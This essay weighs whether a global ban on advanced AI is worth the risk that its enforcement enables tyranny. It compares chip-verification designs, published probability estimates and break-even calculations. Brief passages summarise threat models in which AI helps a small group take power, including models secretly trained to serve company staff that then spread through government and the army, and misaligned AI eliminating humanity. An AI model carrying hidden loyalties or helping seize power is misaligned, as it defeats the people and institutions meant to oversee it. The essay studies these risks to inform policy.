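| Model locking | Encrypts a trained model until someone approves its release | One to five years | Does not stop misuse by the developer |

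Network limits are already losing their effect. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research in which Google DeepMind trained models over connections about a hundred times slower than usual and got similar results.

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist a competent government trying to cheat in secret. When they published their draft in November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate and kept the same range, so the chips would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. Fitting the devices to existing chips might take another year or two. A ban that began before then would have to rely on cameras and resident inspectors, or keep the chips switched off. People worried about surveillance therefore have a reason to want this research funded now, whether or not they support a ban.

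Better chips would also create new dangers. The sealed processor is designed so that regulators can update its rules. Whoever controls the updates could add other rules, such as one against running software that a government dislikes. An office that issues licences could refuse to renew them for its critics. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose publishing the designs so that anyone can check them, and having an international or multilateral body authorise updates. Requiring governments that distrust each other to sign each update would be safer still, as would building processors that can only count operations and can never be reprogrammed to do anything else.

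These methods protect data inside declared data centres. They don't protect a researcher whose employment the government monitors, or a newspaper whose offices the police search for chips. The MIRI draft also allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, because governments would not otherwise accept inspection there. As a result, the organisations best placed to help a faction seize power receive the least scrutiny.

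### Which routes stay open

The companion draft seems the hardest of the published designs to capture. A Director-General would have little chance of escaping control, because they would have no independent source of money and ten votes would be enough to dismiss them. Their chances would be better if chips were controlled remotely with keys that a few officials could use by themselves, but negotiators could rule out such a system in advance.

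Great powers would find a cartel harder to run under the companion draft than under the MIRI draft, because they would have to win over or pay off several other governments. A cartel would still be possible, since a few countries would still own most of the chips and weapons. If the United States and China insisted on the MIRI draft's two-member Council as a condition of joining, no legal barrier would stop them from forming one, and other countries would have to rely on the two staying rivals.

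Every design with a treaty text leaves national governments the most room for abuse, because they would enforce the ban at home and could misuse it without anyone's permission. This abuse would probably come first and harm the most people, but it would not by itself produce a world tyranny, since dissidents could still flee to a country with a better government. That would change if governments agreed to return one another's fugitives as suspected AI criminals. A treaty could guard against this by letting members refuse to hand anyone over until an independent court had seen the evidence.

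## How does the risk of tyranny compare with the AI risk a ban prevents?

Even the best of these designs would leave some risk of tyranny. Whether that is reason enough to reject a ban depends on how much AI risk the ban would remove, and on how likely tyranny would be without it. If we consider only these two dangers, a ban is worth having when

fall in the chance of AI catastrophe × its badness > rise in the chance of lasting tyranny × its badness

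Suppose a ban cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6% and raised the chance of lasting tyranny from 1% to 3%. The ban would be worth having if the two outcomes were equally bad, because the four-point fall is larger than the two-point rise. But if tyranny were three times as bad as the catastrophe, the rise would outweigh the fall and the ban would not be worth having.

Without a ban, advanced AI could itself produce a lasting tyranny, and 80,000 Hours describes several ways this could happen. A government with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or threaten them into submission. Someone inside a democracy could use AI to dismantle the institutions that restrain them. A dictator could use it to keep control of one large country permanently, without conquering any others. A ban would make these outcomes harder to bring about, but it would also create an authority that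 someone could capture and use to impose a tyranny, so the overall chance of tyranny could rise or fall.

If governments' failed attempts to achieve a ban change nothing, their chance of success doesn't affect which risk is larger. A chance of, say, 20% reduces both the risk of tyranny from a ban and the AI risk it prevents to a fifth of what they would be if a ban were certain. The chance of success does matter if failed attempts cause harm, for example by driving research underground.

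### Estimates of lasting tyranny

Few people have put a number on this risk, and their numbers refer to different things.

| Who | Estimate | What it refers to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | 5% | A world totalitarian government arises within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | Admitted guesswork |
| Caplan, 2008 | 0.1% | The same, if the number of independent countries does not fall | Admitted guesswork |
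| Caplan, 2008 | 25% | The same, if the number of countries falls to one | Admitted guesswork |
| Somin, 2008 | "Far less than 50%" | Global totalitarianism within a century or two, once a world government exists | Admitted guess |
| 80,000 Hours, about 2024 | 0.3% | Stable totalitarianism within roughly a century, by any route | Product of three rough guesses |
| Belrose, 2023 | 30–40% | Tyranny, if efforts to pause AI worldwide succeed | "Ballpark" figure without a calculation |

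Caplan repeated his 5% in a post on Econlib (2008). Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 0.5% a century, close to the 80,000 Hours figure. The agreement is weak confirmation, since the later estimate comes from people who had read Caplan.

Caplan's conditional figures are more useful. He puts the chance of a lasting tyranny at 25% if the world ends up with one country and 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall. The MIRI draft would leave every country in existence, so on these figures the danger would be tiny unless the ban later led countries to merge or to become independent in name only. The 25% also includes cases in which a totalitarian state has conquered all the others, so we can't read it as the effect of creating a world government. A peaceful union might be considerably safer.

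Somin gave only an upper limit, in a December 2008 post on The Volokh Conspiracy. He worried about tyranny because totalitarian movements have seized power during crises in countries with little experience of democracy, and he thought most people live in places more like Germany in the 1920s than the United States today. He added that people who want a world government as a precaution against unlikely disasters should take the same precaution against an unlikely tyranny. This is fair, but it doesn't settle which disaster to guard against when avoiding one makes the other more likely.

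The calculation by 80,000 Hours has three steps:

- a 25% chance that new technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a ruler to entrench himself permanently;
- a 25% chance that someone then tries;
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds.

All three inputs are guesses, but if a ban cut the first from 25% to 5% and left the others alone, the total would fall from about 0.3% to 0.06%. The ban would then make tyranny more likely overall only if it also raised the chance of success from 5% to more than 25%. That could happen. 80,000 Hours gives a low figure for success partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, and a cartel of great powers that ran the ban authority would face less resistance.

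Belrose's estimate of the risk of tyranny is by far the highest. In the debate about *AI pause will likely backfire*, which she published on 16 September 2023, she put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if efforts to pause AI worked. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1–2%, so she considered tyranny the most important effect of a global pause. She did not assume that a pause would require a world government, but she thought it would very likely require some form of global governance, and that this was the main way a pause could lead to tyranny.

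Belrose's warning is conditional, though people sometimes misread it as a prediction. She called her opposition to a global pause "disjunctive" because she had two separate objections: a pause would probably fail, and it would be dangerous if it succeeded. She still supported rules that apply once tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities.

Belrose's 30–40% is hard to reconcile with Caplan's estimate, even though he takes the risk of tyranny seriously. If every successful pause led to a single world state, the chance of tyranny at his rate would be 25%. If one in ten did, it would be 2.5%. Belrose may have had shorter tyrannies in mind than Caplan, but then her figure describes something less bad than extinction.

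### Estimates of AI catastrophe

People have made many more estimates of the risk from AI, and they disagree even more. Scher and colleagues collected several:

- Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%.
- Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, gave a 20% chance in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic".
- Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation.
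- In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

The first figure covers only extinction, and the others include disasters that people might survive. In the survey, 62% of respondents gave less than 10%. All of these people know the field well, but most have published no calculation that others could check.

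Forecasters have been less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. However, both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, which is a reason to trust them less on this question.

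In a sceptical reply to Miotti in Persuasion, the author argues that the fear of a takeover is unfounded, but doesn't give a probability. The author denies that intelligence is a single quantity on which machines could overtake people, expects self-improvement to level off as most processes do, and sees no reason why AI systems would form goals of their own. The author also argues that a ban would deprive us of help against real threats such as pandemics. The point about levelling off seems the weakest, because AI could level off well above human ability.

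In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. He would put it at 50% if AI companies did no more for safety than normal commercial incentives require. If AI does not eliminate us, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a partly misaligned AI, a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence, or an obedient AI controlled by an abhorrent regime. His figures imply a 24% chance of such an outcome (0.8 × 0.3). He doesn't say how much of that is tyranny, but even a tenth of it would be 2.4%, eight times the total from 80,000 Hours.

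### Three sets of numbers

The table below compares the two risks for a critic, a defender and someone in between. The critic's numbers are the midpoints of Belrose's ranges, plus the 80,000 Hours estimate for the risk of tyranny without a ban. Belrose was describing a pause that works, so the critic's ban is assumed to remove all the AI risk. The defender's 80% AI risk stands in for MIRI's view that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be fatal.

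The middle case assumes a 10% risk from AI, which is a common estimate, and a 2% risk of tyranny without a ban. A ban halves the risk of tyranny to 1%, but it also adds 2.5 percentage points because it could lead to a world state. This assumes that one successful ban in ten leads to a world state, and that such a state has a 25% chance of becoming totalitarian, which is Caplan's estimate.

| | Critic | Middle | Defender |
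|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe without a ban | 1.5% | 10% | 80% |
| Share of this risk that the ban removes | All | Half | Half |
| Fall in the chance of AI catastrophe | 1.5 points | 5 points | 40 points |
| Chance of lasting tyranny without a ban | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of lasting tyranny with a ban | 35% | 3.5% | 3% |
| Change in the chance of tyranny | +34.7 points | +1.5 points | −2 points |
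| Break-even rise, if both are equally bad | 1.5 points | 5 points | 40 points |
| Is the ban worth having? | No | Yes | Yes |

The break-even rise is the most a ban can increase the risk of tyranny and still be worth having. If tyranny is b times as bad as an AI catastrophe, the break-even rise is the amount by which the ban reduces AI risk, divided by b.

For someone who puts AI risk at around 10%, whether a ban is worthwhile depends mostly on the chance of tyranny under it. If this person in the middle accepted the critic's 35%, the ban would look terrible. If the critic accepted the middle estimates for tyranny, the two risks would balance exactly, even with an AI risk of only 1.5%. The defender would still want the ban at a 35% chance of tyranny, because the 30-point rise in that risk is smaller than the 40 points of AI risk the ban prevents. Critics who want to persuade people in the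 middle therefore need to defend a figure like Belrose's. The history of international enforcement bodies gives little support for one that high.

Whether the ban is worth having also depends on how much of the AI risk it removes. In the middle case, it must remove at least 15%. It could easily remove less, because somebody may break it within a few decades, and because a ban that people later lift may only have postponed the danger. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that the prospect of a pause lowers the risk by just a few points, mainly because a pause may only postpone the danger. But he also sees a difference of 20 percentage points in risk between a company that gives a good alignment team years to work and one that treats safety as an afterthought. A ban would give researchers those years, but they might not be able to use them well. Belrose expects the quality of alignment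 research to fall considerably once it loses touch with progress in AI.

Other disasters could also happen during a ban. Alexander gives bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline each a 5% chance of destroying us within a thirty-year pause, or about 14% in total. Most of this risk would exist without a ban too, so only the part that advanced AI would have prevented counts against the ban. Alexander still thinks a pause would probably be worth it, partly because it might make dictatorship less likely.

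### Would tyranny be likelier without a ban?

Defenders of a ban can argue that it would also lower the risk of tyranny, which is a stronger reply to critics than the size of the AI risk. Scher and colleagues hold that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk" than their proposed agreement. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps in partnership with a government. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. If Scher and colleagues are right, a ban does not require trading one risk against the other.

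*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems loyal to him in place of people who might have resisted. A company's staff could secretly train models to serve them, and those models could later spread through the government and the army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

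Alexander finds a coup by an AI company hard to believe, because the chief executive would need help from the alignment team, and security staff ought to notice unauthorised changes to a model. A coup by a government worries him more, though he thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and stop it. His argument about companies depends on humans continuing to do the checking. As companies hand more of their research and security to AI, fewer people would have to join the conspiracy.

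Scher and colleagues can't make full use of this argument, because a ruler can only govern through a superintelligence that obeys him, and there can be no tyranny if misaligned AI kills everyone. In the defender's column above, there is only a 20% chance that anyone survives AI, so the chance of tyranny without a ban can't be higher than 20%. The argument is strongest against critics like Belrose, who expect alignment to succeed. If there is a 98% chance that advanced AI will do what its owners want, a 10% chance that a small group uses it to take permanent control would add almost ten points to the risk of tyranny without a ban.

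Critics can answer that the remedy is to spread AI more widely. Belrose favours publishing models for anyone to use, partly on principle and partly because she sees a plausible case that this makes a sudden leap by one developer less dangerous. Open models would help against a group that relied on exclusive access, but they would help less against a president who already commands the army. They would also give more people the means to misuse AI.

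A ban may only postpone the danger of coups, just as it may only postpone the danger of misalignment. If researchers used the time to solve alignment but governments did nothing about concentrated power, tyranny might even become more likely, because advanced AI would be more likely to obey its owner. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might solve the problem of concentrated power before they lift the ban, but that condition could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

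### Bostrom's case against waiting

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. One is that governments build a strong control apparatus to enforce it and the future shifts "in a more totalitarian direction". Another is that they exempt national security, so that AI work moves into the military, where there is less oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Bostrom also fears, as Barnett does in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, that a brief moratorium could become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

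The best objection to Scher and colleagues' reply is the danger of a military exemption. A ban lowers the risk of AI-enabled coups only if it binds armies and intelligence agencies as tightly as it binds companies, and the MIRI draft would allow lighter checks at military and intelligence sites. If a secret military project survived the ban, people who already had weapons would also have the most advanced AI, and no company could match it. In the middle column of the table, the ban would then no longer halve the existing risk of tyranny. If that risk stayed at 2%, the ban would raise the overall risk of tyranny by 2.5 percentage points instead of 1.5, which is still below the break-even rise of five.

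Most of Bostrom's paper concerns the benefits that people would lose by waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have on average about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. When x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once rather than never increases life expectancy if

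(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. When he assumes that safety improves during a delay, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

The comparison should also include the deaths that superintelligence could have prevented during a ban, which could easily outweigh the risk of tyranny. Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. Over a thirty-year ban, that is about 1.9 billion, or 23% of the people now alive. If superintelligence could have prevented all those deaths from the first day, the delay would cause as many expected deaths as a 23-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. A ban of that length would then clearly do more harm than good in the middle case, where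 it lowers AI risk by five points.

That is an upper limit, because nobody could build superintelligence on the first day of a ban or cure everything the day after. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. This choice matters a great deal, because extinction would prevent every later life, while future generations would lose very little from a thirty-year delay. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

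Bostrom counts only people now alive, and it makes little difference to them whether a tyranny lasts eighty years or eight thousand. The special fear of *stable* totalitarianism makes sense only for someone who cares about people not yet born, and such a person should also give extinction much more weight than it has in Bostrom's model.

### Is tyranny as bad as extinction?

In the table, the two count as equally bad. 80,000 Hours thinks a stable totalitarian regime could be as bad as extinction or worse, because billions of people would suffer with very little hope of recovery. It also worries that, if AI systems turn out to deserve moral consideration, a state could mistreat them on a vast scale.

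Alexander is far less gloomy, at least about tyrants who take over with the help of AI. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that things would probably go fine after most successful coups of this kind. A completely secure dictator in a world of abundance, he says, would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic. This overlooks ideology. The Nazis murdered millions of people who posed no threat to them, and the Khmer Rouge killed to remake society as well as to protect themselves. A tyranny that grew out of an AI ban would probably also lack the abundance, because nobody would have built the AI to produce it.

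Two things largely determine how tyranny compares with extinction. One is r, the chance that people eventually get free, early enough to have most of their future ahead of them. The other is v, the quality of life under the tyranny if they never do. On this scale, a free life has the value 1 and no life at all has the value 0, so a life of great suffering is negative. Extinction loses the whole value of the future, while tyranny loses

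b = (1 − r) × (1 − v)

| Chance of eventual recovery | Life half as good as in freedom (v = 0.5) | Life no better than none (v = 0) | Life as bad as freedom is good (v = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With no chance of recovery, tyranny is worse than extinction if life under it is worse than no life. With an even chance of recovery, tyranny is worse only if life under it is bad by more than a free life is good. Most people under harsh dictatorships seem to want to go on living, which suggests that v, the value of life under tyranny, is usually above zero, although it may have been well below zero for prisoners in the worst camps. Someone who thinks suffering matters much more than happiness would choose lower values of v and might consider tyranny worse than extinction even with a fair chance of recovery.

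The chance of recovery can be substantial even for a tyranny that meets Caplan's definition. One that ended after 1,500 years would be a horror for some sixty generations, but people could still have a very long future afterwards, which extinction would rule out.

The world also seems more likely to recover from a tyranny that grew out of a ban than from one created by an AI-enabled coup, because rulers who obeyed the ban themselves would lack the AI that *AGI and Lock-in* describes as a basis for permanent rule.

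In the middle case, the ban would be a mistake only if tyranny were more than 3.3 times as bad as an AI catastrophe. If that catastrophe is extinction and people could never recover from the tyranny, v would have to be below −2.3, meaning that life under tyranny would be more than twice as bad as a free life is good. If people had an even chance of recovering, v would have to be below about −5.7.
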